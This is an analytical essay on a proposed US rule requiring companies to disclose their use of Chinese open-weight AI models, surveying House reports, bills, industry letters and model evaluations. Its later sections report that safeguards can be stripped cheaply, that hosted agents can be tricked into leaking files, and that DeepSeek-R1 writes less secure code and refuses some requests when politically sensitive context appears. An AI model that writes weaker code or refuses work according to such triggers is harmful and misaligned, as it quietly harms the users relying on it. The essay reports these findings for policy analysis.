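AI experts told Reuters that the tool probably posed no national security risk, which is easy to believe because the comments it searched were already public. But it was politically embarrassing. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, saw a clear contradiction in the government competing with China over advanced AI while one of its agencies chose a Chinese model, according to 凤凰网's *美国《联邦公报》网站被曝使用阿里巴巴Qwen AI模型，上线后迅速下线* (2026).

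The episode helps the case for disclosure in one respect, because if the White House did not know what a federal website was running, it has little chance of knowing what thousands of private companies run. The tool's quick removal may also have encouraged officials who hoped that publicity would be enough. But a federal agency has a much stronger reason than a private company to drop a model the White House dislikes. The National Archives also gave up only a search box, while Airbnb would have to replace a large part of its customer service.

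## The House investigators' case for disclosure and for more

Two House Republicans had been asking American companies about Chinese models for months when Reuters reported the November plan. They were Moolenaar, of the select committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino of New York, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. Moolenaar welcomed the plan. Two days later he and Garbarino published the joint House report, in which they go well beyond a notice on a company's website and call for bans on Chinese models in some kinds of work and government help for American ones.

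### From two letters to a report

The chairmen favoured restrictions on Chinese AI companies before they wrote to American users. In December 2025 they joined other Republicans in urging the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, which would limit the Pentagon's ability to contract with them, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

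On 29 April 2026, six days after Kratsios sent his memo on distillation, the chairmen wrote to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere. They asked which Chinese models each company used and why, Semafor reported. In the Anysphere letter they focused on Moonshot, which developed the model that Composer 2 is built on and which American officials and companies suspected of distillation. They argued that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and so can give terrorists and criminals access to dangerous abilities.

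The chairmen raised the security of customers' data with Airbnb and said that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". That is a very strong claim about a customer service assistant, and the passages of the letter that the House Homeland Security Committee published offer little support for it beyond the accusation of copying. The House Select Committee on China went further the same day, saying that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Few people would consider holiday lettings critical infrastructure, though code written with Cursor could end up in a power company's systems.

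The chairmen also cited estimates that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later. Nobody measures global AI workloads directly, so these estimates presumably come from a marketplace such as OpenRouter and have the same weaknesses as its other figures.

By late July, when the chairmen wrote to DoorDash, they had held discussions with both companies and their tone was milder. They accepted that American firms might have practical reasons to use Chinese models, such as lower costs and avoiding reliance on a few closed providers. They now asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). This was a concession because it implies that some uses of a Chinese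 model are acceptable.

Despite the concession, the mood in Washington had not softened. On 22 July Kratsios had said that Moonshot might have trained its models on advanced hardware it was not authorised to obtain. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* quotes a State Department spokesperson, who told CNBC that Chinese models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives". The House Select Committee on China's announcement of the DoorDash letter, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, stressed that the models lack guardrails to stop people using them for attacks.

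For the final report, the committees reviewed documents and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They also received classified briefings, consulted American frontier developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door meetings with agencies and academics. The report is therefore a good source on those three companies, but it is a poor guide to how common the use of Chinese models is, because the committees chose companies already publicly known to use them. The frontier developers they consulted compete with the Chinese ones, and part of the evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

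### Five findings

The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee has five findings, which in plainer words are:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model competes with them on price and performance.
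3. Much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
4. China gives away open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, with state policy and money behind it, and has begun to charge for them.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

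Disclosure would mostly help with the tracking problem. Given the finding about price, it may not be enough, because a company with no good American substitute could keep using a Chinese model even if the notice embarrassed it. The chairmen seem to recognise this. On 20 November they asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. American open-weight models already exist, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines, but the chairmen complain that they are not good enough for the price.

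The chairmen could support their case on distillation with the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies described a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get around American developers' geographic restrictions, and said that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If the agencies are right, an American company that uses Kimi benefits from distillation whether it knows it or not, and a notice would at least make that benefit visible. But a notice would not reveal the American firms that help supply training data, because a company can sell data to a Chinese laboratory without using any of its models.

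The chairmen have decent evidence that Beijing wants foreign companies to use Chinese models. China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which comes close to openly describing lock-in. The chairmen add that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings under a title that accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

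Open weights are an unusual way to make customers dependent, though, because the developer cannot take them back. If Alibaba doubled its prices, Airbnb could keep running the versions of Qwen it already has. It would become dependent later, when those versions had fallen behind and it wanted the next one. The chairmen point to the new licence terms for large users, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Both would hurt a company that had built its products around Qwen and could not easily switch to another model family. A company that can switch in a week has much less to fear, and more companies will be able to do so as American open-weight models improve.

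Much of the chairmen's evidence on rising risk concerns hacking. They write that in September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They add that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but disclosure by American companies would do almost nothing to reduce them. The attacker in South Korea would not have disclosed using the model, and the banks could have been breached whichever models they used themselves.

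### Huawei, ZTE and DJI

The chairmen's report begins in 2012, when the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies, was a direct threat to American networks. Most of the phone carriers that kept buying it were small, rural ones, which found that it was cheap and worked well enough. Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to remove and replace the equipment. DJI, a Chinese company, then won American customers in much the same way with cheap drones. By the time the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025, police departments, farmers, surveyors and the operators of power grids and pipelines were using DJI's drones.

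The chairmen say both cases followed the same pattern. A cheap product solved a real problem and spread. Despite early warnings, the government acted only after the product had become slow and expensive to remove. If AI models follow the same path, acting now would cost the least, because companies have not yet built thousands of products on them.

This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it doesn't favour a public notice over stronger measures. The intelligence committee's 2012 warning publicly named both manufacturers, and the carriers kept buying from them. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, expects the same to happen with AI. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities would "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end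 cost". If he is right, the government would need to change the price or the rules.

Unlike the 2012 warning, the November plan would name the buyers, which might matter. Airbnb has a famous brand to protect, while a rural phone company with few competitors had less reason to worry about what customers thought of its radios.

The comparison also holds only if a Chinese model is dangerous in roughly the way a Chinese radio is. The history of Huawei shows how long a government can take to respond to a threat, but officials still have to show that Chinese models pose a similar one.

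### A file instead of a radio

The chairmen think AI models will be harder to deal with than the earlier products. An engineer can find a radio on a cell tower and take it down, but renamed copies of a model can sit unnoticed inside other companies' products, as Kimi did inside Cursor. The chairmen also say replacing a model can take months of work.

Replacing a model in months would still be much faster than the telecoms programme, which took years. A company that reaches Qwen through an American host can redirect its requests to another model, and the remaining work is testing, although Airbnb's customised versions would take longer to replace. A company that runs its own copy of Qwen also needs nothing more from Alibaba, whereas carriers with Huawei radios had to plan for spare parts and repairs.

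The main difficulty with models is likely to be finding them, whereas with radios it was paying for the removal, and this strengthens the case for some kind of inventory. Every year of delay makes the inventory harder to compile, as people build new models from old ones and the staff who chose the original model change jobs.

The chairmen are less careful about how widespread the problem already is. They write that Americans encounter AI daily without knowing it, for example when a pharmacy texts that a prescription is ready or a bank asks about an unusual purchase. They then write that the developers behind such systems increasingly "answer to Beijing". A reader could easily take this as a claim that particular pharmacies or banks use Chinese models, but the chairmen do not make that claim.

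### "Know What Is Running"

The chairmen make 12 recommendations in five groups. The second group, "Know What Is Running", is the most relevant to disclosure. The first is "Build the American Alternative", and the other three cover sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and long-term rules agreed with allies. Smalley's account includes two recommendations that would help people find out what a product contains: a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials.

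A provenance standard would specify what companies must record about a model's origins, such as the base model, its developer and any later changes. The November plan would need something similar to settle cases such as Thomson Reuters' retrained version of Qwen.

Smalley does not specify who would have to write the bill of materials (the list of what is inside an AI product) or who would receive it. Suppliers normally give such lists to their customers, and a government agency can demand one as a condition of a contract, so the public might never see it. If a bank wanted to buy Cursor, for example, its security staff would learn from Anysphere's list that Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5. They could then allow it, restrict it to unimportant code, or buy something else.

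Anyone could read a website notice, but it might contain only one sentence, and the bank's staff would have to think of looking for it. It would also put pressure on Anysphere's reputation in a way that a private list would not. The private list is clearly more useful to a buyer trying to manage a risk, but it is nearly useless to an official who mainly wants companies to feel embarrassed about using Chinese models, because people outside the deal wouldn't hear about it.

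A company with bills of materials from all its suppliers could quickly write an accurate notice. Without them, it might post a wrong one in good faith, so a government that wanted reliable notices would probably have to start with the bills of materials.

The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans would require the lists, because a defence contractor cannot promise that its work is free of Chinese models unless it knows what is inside its programmers' tools, and the government cannot check the promise without similar information. This is the main reason to see disclosure as a first step in the chairmen's scheme, with most of its value coming from the restrictions it would make possible.

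These bans would still allow many ordinary business uses of Chinese models. A power company might have to keep Qwen away from the software that controls its grid but could perhaps still use it to answer questions about bills, depending on how officials defined a sensitive function. Airbnb and DoorDash could probably keep most of their Chinese models, since room booking and food delivery are not critical infrastructure. Although the November plan is supposed to be the milder option, it would affect Airbnb more directly than the bans would.

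The chairmen also recommend that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. Publishing the test results would make any form of disclosure more useful, because most customers who read that a company uses Qwen have no way to judge whether they should mind.

### Bills in Congress

The recommendations have no legal force, and Congress would have to pass laws to carry out many of them. Several earlier bills overlap with the report, but they would mostly have the government publish information about Chinese models or control its own purchases. They would not require companies such as Airbnb to announce which models they use.

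The Open-Source AI Leadership Act comes closest to the report's proposal for systematic evaluation. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the Colorado Republican who introduced it, says it would require the Commerce Department to assess leading models from foreign adversaries and publish the findings. The assessments would cover risks to personal data and supply chains, accuracy and censorship, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Commerce would also compare the models with American open ones on cost, capabilities, performance and adoption. It would struggle to measure adoption unless companies disclosed which models they were running, because self-hosted use leaves little trace.

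Evans's definition of an American open model may also be hard to apply to retrained Chinese models. It covers models that US persons develop and make available, and excludes those developed by entities that a foreign adversary controls. An American company's retrained version of Qwen seems to meet the first condition, but whether it is excluded depends on who counts as its developer. *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026), from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, lists the bill as H.R. 10152 in the legislation for 1 September. The subcommittee passed it that day and sent it to the full committee.

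Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would keep models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of federal agencies. A bipartisan group introduced it in both chambers in June 2025, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). The government would have to keep a public list of foreign adversaries' AI models and update it every 180 days, according to Engineering Review. MeriTalk says exceptions would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office, but Engineering Review reports that an agency head could approve one and notify both. The act had apparently not become law by October 2026, when Moolenaar was still speaking of a bill, very likely this one, that would extend the DeepSeek ban to all adversaries' models.

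The public list would name models, not their users, but it could still affect private companies. Banks and insurers might start asking their suppliers about the listed models, much as a company might avoid a firm on a sanctions list even when the deal is legal. Officials could also use the list to define a Chinese model for the November plan.

Janelle Bynum's proposal in Congress, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, comes closer to a bill of materials. It would add a section on an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" for Defense Department contracts. The department would have to change its purchasing rules so that it could not sign, renew or extend certain contracts, presumably unless the supplier provided the list. Contractors would report to the Pentagon, and its contracts give them a strong reason to comply. A retailer with no government business would not have to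 disclose anything under the proposal.

Other proposals deal with the Chinese developers. A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctioning them, as Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported in April. SC Media reported soon afterwards that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed legislation of this kind. Dang's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* describes a draft bill that would give the State Department 180 days to report on China's AI development, naming the country's leading companies and comparing its systems with American ones.

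### Where the Democrats stand

By early December, no prominent Democrat appears to have publicly objected to or endorsed the joint House report or the November plan. Two Republican chairmen issued the report, whereas Moolenaar had presented an earlier one on DeepSeek with Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the select committee's senior Democrat (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*). Ro Khanna had replaced Krishnamoorthi by April 2026, when Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, addressed him as the ranking member. The change may have made a bipartisan report less likely, or the chairmen may simply have preferred to run the inquiry themselves.

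Democrats have supported several ideas related to the disclosure plan. Krishnamoorthi co-sponsored the No Adversarial AI Act, Bynum is a Democrat, and the vote in the Foreign Affairs Committee was unanimous. In July, members of both parties on the two investigating committees took part in a war game about AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. But the measures Democrats supported all concern foreign copying or government purchases, so their support is not strong evidence that they would vote to make a private company tell the public which AI model answers its customers' questions.

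## The case against restriction from companies and from Beijing

American companies and the Chinese government have argued at length against restricting Chinese AI models, but hardly anyone has argued against the November disclosure plan. The companies made their case in July 2026 against a ban they feared, so only some of their arguments apply to disclosure.

### Replies to the November plan

Airbnb, the only company the three sources gave as an example, defended how it uses Chinese models in the statement Reuters quoted, but took no position on disclosure. It said the models were all open-source and that it ran them only through approved American providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected". That addresses the worry about guests' data but not the House chairmen's worry about dependence. Airbnb could comply with a disclosure rule by posting much the same statement on its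 website, though it would probably have to name Qwen.

Moonshot, DoorDash and SpaceX, which owns Anysphere, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Companies often ignore reporters' deadlines, so their silence is weak evidence of their views. DoorDash's earlier comments suggest how it might defend itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DoorDash's leadership planned to keep the most sensitive work with a US provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models, because those were dramatically cheaper. A one-line notice would not mention this split, so DoorDash might prefer a longer one.

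The Chinese embassy told Reuters that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian had said nearly the same thing on 23 July when asked about a possible ban and the accusations against Moonshot, according to a Global Times article republished by 凤凰网. The embassy seems to have used a stock reply, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to disclosure in particular.

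By early December, no trade association, investor, hosting company or AI laboratory appears to have taken a public position on the plan. They may be waiting for a draft, since the plan is known only from one news story and may never be adopted. A company that objected publicly would also invite questions about which Chinese models it uses.

### The startups' letter

In July, after the release of Kimi K3, news outlets reported that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group, wrote to the administration to oppose a ban. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the letter, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

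HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that the group sent letters to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. The version translated in Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026) is addressed to Lutnick and Kratsios and copied to Trump. Kratsios, whose office later discussed the disclosure plan, therefore received the startups' arguments almost four months before Reuters reported the plan.

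The founders argued that a ban on downloads would not stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. They said American startups would pay more for AI while their foreign competitors could still use any model, so the ban would "function as a tax on intelligence". It would also entrench the companies that already dominate the market.

Their main evidence was a survey of Y Combinator founders. Nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their production workloads on open-weight models, and the great majority used American hosts or their own hardware. The survey covers only young technology companies in one accelerator's network, so it does not show how common open models are among businesses in general. It also counts open-weight models from every country, and the founders did not give a figure for Chinese ones. Most of the affected companies probably used Chinese models, because they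 receive so much of American spending on open models.

Suhail Doshi, a member of the association who founded the AI infrastructure startup Particle, went further, saying that hundreds of companies would collapse immediately and that Anthropic would benefit because startups would have to buy its models (The Standard, *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*). Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, names OpenAI as another likely winner. Doshi's forecast is probably too gloomy, because some startups could switch to an American open-weight model and others could raise their prices. But a company that makes a few cents on each request might not survive a large increase in the cost of AI. An unnamed White House official dismissed the reports of coming action as baseless speculation.

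In the Chinese translation of their letter, the founders accept stricter security and purchasing requirements for foreign adversaries' models used in government, national security and critical infrastructure. They say that hosting published weights in the United States, fine-tuning them or using them in an ordinary business should not be enough to trigger stricter requirements, unless a foreign party keeps control of the model, has remote access to it or can see the data.

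Airbnb's use, as the company describes it, is almost exactly what the founders wanted to exempt. Requiring Airbnb to disclose it would conflict with their principle, although they were probably thinking of something more burdensome than a sentence on a website. Like the House chairmen, the founders would concentrate the strictest rules on government work and critical infrastructure.

The founders also asked the government to focus on what it can observe and enforce, and to give every control a stated aim, a way to measure its results and a review date. Reuters reported an aim for the November plan but no way to measure results and no review date, and self-hosted models would be hard to observe. A published rule could fix some of these problems. The association offered to work with agencies on tracing where models come from, so its members might accept some form of record-keeping.

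### The larger companies' statement

Two days after the startups' letter, a group of larger companies published a statement titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". NVIDIA's version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signers, including Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, counted 32 the same day, including OpenAI, in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

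DoorDash and SpaceX, two of the companies that did not reply to Reuters in November, are on the longer list of signatories, so they had publicly defended open-weight models in July. Amazon and Fireworks AI, which host Chinese models, also signed. Airbnb and Anthropic are not on the list.

The signers did not mention China or discuss disclosure. They argued that open-weight models make AI cheaper, increase competition, and let customers control their data without becoming tied to one provider. They asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". A company could agree with all of this and still support a notice about Chinese models. Nvidia and Reflection AI, for example, both signed and make American open-weight models, which might gain customers if Chinese ones became embarrassing to use. But Nvidia's chief executive,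 Jensen Huang, praised the Chinese models in an interview with Axios that 凤凰网 also reported, and said that people should use excellent open models.

The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of a model once it has released the weights, and altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". House investigators complain about the same difficulty, which makes this a useful admission from companies that host and alter such models. The admission supports keeping records of a model's origin before people alter it further.

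The signers nevertheless thought openness would improve security overall, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability, and because outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can download. In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the statement but thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more. With a sufficiently capable model, someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it could take years. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions.

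In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that everyone who commented had a business reason to oppose a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, a coding company that builds on other developers' models, benefits from cheaper ones, and its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese developers. OpenAI may have feared that officials would start deciding which models companies could offer. These motives do not make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason not to treat the 270 signatures as independent judgements.

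### A notice instead of a ban

The startups' most dramatic argument does not apply to disclosure. A company that posts a notice can keep its model, so there is no reason to expect hundreds of companies to collapse on the day the rule takes effect. A rule for companies' websites also would not affect university researchers, so it would not cause the harm feared by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser. He told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

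A weaker form of the argument still applies if the notice works as officials reportedly hope. Suppose a startup sells hospitals a note-taking tool built on Kimi, and the hospitals refuse to buy it after reading the notice. The startup could still legally use Kimi, but it would have to pay for another model or lose its customers. The harm would be smaller than under a ban because it would affect only companies whose customers cared about the notice. But if the notice would reduce the use of Chinese models, the administration cannot easily claim that it would cost American companies almost nothing.

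Mandatory disclosure would also give companies more to explain in compliance, procurement, financing and dealings with customers, according to a team led by Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team made this criticism, quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), more than two months before Reuters reported the November plan. The point is fair whatever its source. Even if the notice is quick to write, answering a bank's security questionnaire about it could take weeks. A large company has staff for that work, but a startup usually does not. But a startup with five engineers probably knows which models it uses better than a company with thousands of employees does.

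The claim that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading abroad is barely relevant to a notice, which would cover American companies' use of the models. The argument about control of data gives companies a reason to prefer a detailed notice that could include where the model runs.

Amodei wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same argument applies to disclosure, since a disclosure requirement would not reach those attackers either, as with the South Korean bank breaches. This is a strong objection if officials justify disclosure as protection against misuse, but not if they justify it by companies' dependence on the models or by flaws in them.

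The larger companies' argument for openness also partly supports disclosure. If researchers found a serious flaw in one version of Qwen, they could warn the companies that had named that version on their websites. But attackers could read those websites too, so it might be safer to give the exact version to customers and regulators than to publish it.

### Whether official warnings protect American laboratories

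Some critics suspect that official warnings about Chinese models are meant to protect American AI companies from cheaper competitors. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the argument became more heated in July because of a post on X by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI. Gao and Huang quote Ball as writing that the government did not need to ban open source, only to "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Soft law is official guidance that is not legally binding.

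The technology entrepreneur Will Manidis replied with the charge of hidden protection, and Ball answered that he had been predicting what would happen, not advocating it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also treats the post as a prediction. Gao and Huang present it as advice, and the lines they quote fit either reading. Ball had already left the government, so what officials did afterwards is better evidence of their intentions than his wording. Axios' sources had already described plans to publicize security risks and put pressure on companies, which is close to what Ball wrote.

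Truth on the Market objects that such a campaign could use vague warnings to drive customers away from Chinese models without meeting the usual burden of proof. American developers who accused Chinese companies of dumping models at unfairly low prices would need evidence of underpricing and of injury to American industry. They would have trouble making that case, because a developer that gives its weights away has no obvious way to raise prices later and recover its losses.

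A disclosure rule fits this description only in part. It would single out Chinese models without proof that any particular one was dangerous. But a clear rule would reduce uncertainty, because companies would know what to post and could then keep using the models. Gao and Huang report that Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Bloomberg that the climate created by regulatory uncertainty might matter more than "the precise actions". If he is right, a plan that officials discuss but never settle could discourage more companies than a finished rule would.

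American developers of closed models would probably gain from any measure that made Chinese open-weight models less popular, but it is much harder to show that the disclosure plan is meant to help them. OpenAI signed the July statement in support of open weights. Amodei wrote that a ban on American businesses using them "would protect US AI companies from competition", and said that this had never been his goal. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an obvious interest in appearing reasonable, and neither was talking about disclosure. But the House chairmen also want the government to support American open-weight models, which would compete with the two companies' paid services, and this makes it less likely that the chairmen are trying to protect them.

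Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios noted that American models had no detailed safety standards yet. A disclosure rule based on the same principle would require companies to name all the models they use, whatever their origin. Such a rule would be difficult to call protectionist and would tell customers more. But it would do less to single out Chinese models, and singling them out seems to be much of the point of the November plan.

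### Beijing's position

The Chinese government has mostly responded to restrictions with the complaint that Lin and the embassy made, that the United States is politicizing a commercial and technical matter.

Chinese commentators have been more specific than officials. Wang's team told Gao and Huang that the United States wanted to block the spread of Chinese models but feared that a full ban would be hard to enforce and would anger American industry. It was therefore trying to create a "chilling effect" in which companies "dare not use, do not want to use and cannot publicly use" Chinese models. Reuters later gave a similar account of why officials avoided a ban in the November plan. The commentators were also responding to a 29 July opinion piece in which Tal Feldman, who had built AI models for the US government, argued that products based on Chinese models should carry a country-of-origin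 label.

The phrase "cannot publicly use" overstates the effect of a notice, because a company that complied would be using the model publicly. Notices might even help Alibaba if enough well-known companies named Qwen and nothing went wrong.

Beijing has also responded to the accusation of distillation by accusing US companies of the same practice. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying on 27 July that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" during research, development and training. The ministry introduced the claim with "It is understood" and, in the sentence CNA quoted, named no company and gave no evidence.

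The claim is still plausible. A developer can download Qwen, run it on its own servers and collect as many answers as it likes for training. It does not need fake accounts, and whether it breaks any rule depends on the model's licence. American officials make a more serious charge, that Chinese developers use deception to get access to closed models, so the two kinds of distillation are not equivalent even if the ministry is right.

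The ministry's claim could still complicate the November plan. If officials decided that a model trained on Qwen's answers counted as Chinese, some American developers might have to post notices about models they regard as their own.

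## Whether a Chinese model run on American servers is still a risk

Airbnb says in its defence that it runs Chinese models only through American providers that protect its data. Moolenaar responds that risks remain. Both can be right, because they are mostly talking about different risks. American hosting protects well against customers' data ending up in China. It does much less about the model's behaviour, which depends on the weights and is the same on a server in Virginia as on one in Hangzhou. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee write in their joint report that a company that adopts a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it".

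Much of the public evidence on how Chinese models behave comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluated DeepSeek in 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The head of that department, Secretary Lutnick, said the DeepSeek results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. But CAISI explains its methods in some detail, and its more recent results are more favourable to a Chinese model than Lutnick's remark would suggest.

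### Data reaching China

A company that uses DeepSeek's own API has to trust both DeepSeek's intentions and its competence. The House select committee's finding about data sent to China concerns its intentions. As for its competence, the security company Wiz found in January 2025 that DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet.

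Neither problem arises when an American company runs the weights itself. The weights cannot open a network connection. The software that loads them can, but the company chooses that software and can block its outgoing traffic. DHS's worry that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware" has some basis, because certain older file formats can carry program code along with the weights. Newer formats hold only the weights, and a company can accept only those formats.

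CAISI uses Chinese models in the same way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending anything to either developer. Its results therefore apply fairly directly to self-hosted models, but CAISI warns that tests through the developers' APIs might come out differently, especially on security. CAISI's use of the files doesn't prove that they are harmless, because a testing laboratory takes precautions that a food delivery company might not.

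Hosting a Chinese model on American servers leaves one real gap in protection. Many companies now use models as agents, which read email, search the web and send messages on their own. An outsider could trick such an agent into sending a customer's file to the wrong address, wherever the server is. The same could happen with an American model, so a Chinese model is riskier in this respect only if it is easier to trick.

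### Political slant in answers

Chinese models give slanted answers on subjects that matter to Beijing, even when a company runs them on its own servers. How much of the slant an American customer would see depends heavily on the language used.

In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, by comparing its answers with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The answers matched about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company whose customers write in English would therefore encounter far fewer of these talking points than one whose customers write in Chinese.

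CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek found that its models echoed inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's rate could still be low if the American models rarely echoed them. But CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so a filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the result.

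This hardly matters for most of the uses that companies have described. The Chinese Communist Party's view of Taiwan is unlikely to come up when a guest asks Airbnb's assistant for a refund. Such bias would matter in a news summary, a school's homework helper or a research tool for investors. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan worry in *Hawkish AI?* that these biases will spread as institutions and companies build on open models. Their test was about foreign policy, where DeepSeek's preferences resembled those of other models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation. That is a reason for a government department to be careful with the model, but it isn't obviously a bias Beijing would have wanted.

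A company can also reduce the slant. CTGT, an AI company, tested Chinese models and smaller "student" models distilled from them on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the censorship could be undone. The student models lost some ability in the process, scoring well on financial reasoning but far below the Kimi models. CTGT was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be useful. If the result holds, readers would learn little about slant from a notice that lists only "Qwen" or "Kimi", because two companies could name the same base model and get quite different answers.

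### Less secure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, even if those subjects had nothing to do with the programming.

CrowdStrike's researchers ran the full downloaded R1 model, which ruled out interference from DeepSeek's app or API. They gave it 50 coding tasks and varied the background details, such as who the software was for or where the customer was based. They repeated each combination five times, for about 30,000 requests per model. Without any sensitive detail, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models nearly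 always complied.

The researchers did not show intent, and they thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code for its critics. They thought the bad code was more likely a side effect of Chinese rules that require models to follow official values. Training a model to respond negatively to certain words may also make its other work worse when those words appear. This is plausible but untested. The practical effect on a Tibetan charity would be much the same either way. If the flaws are a side effect, they should be patchy and change from one version to the next, whereas a deliberate programme would probably aim for something more useful than a modest rise in ordinary mistakes.

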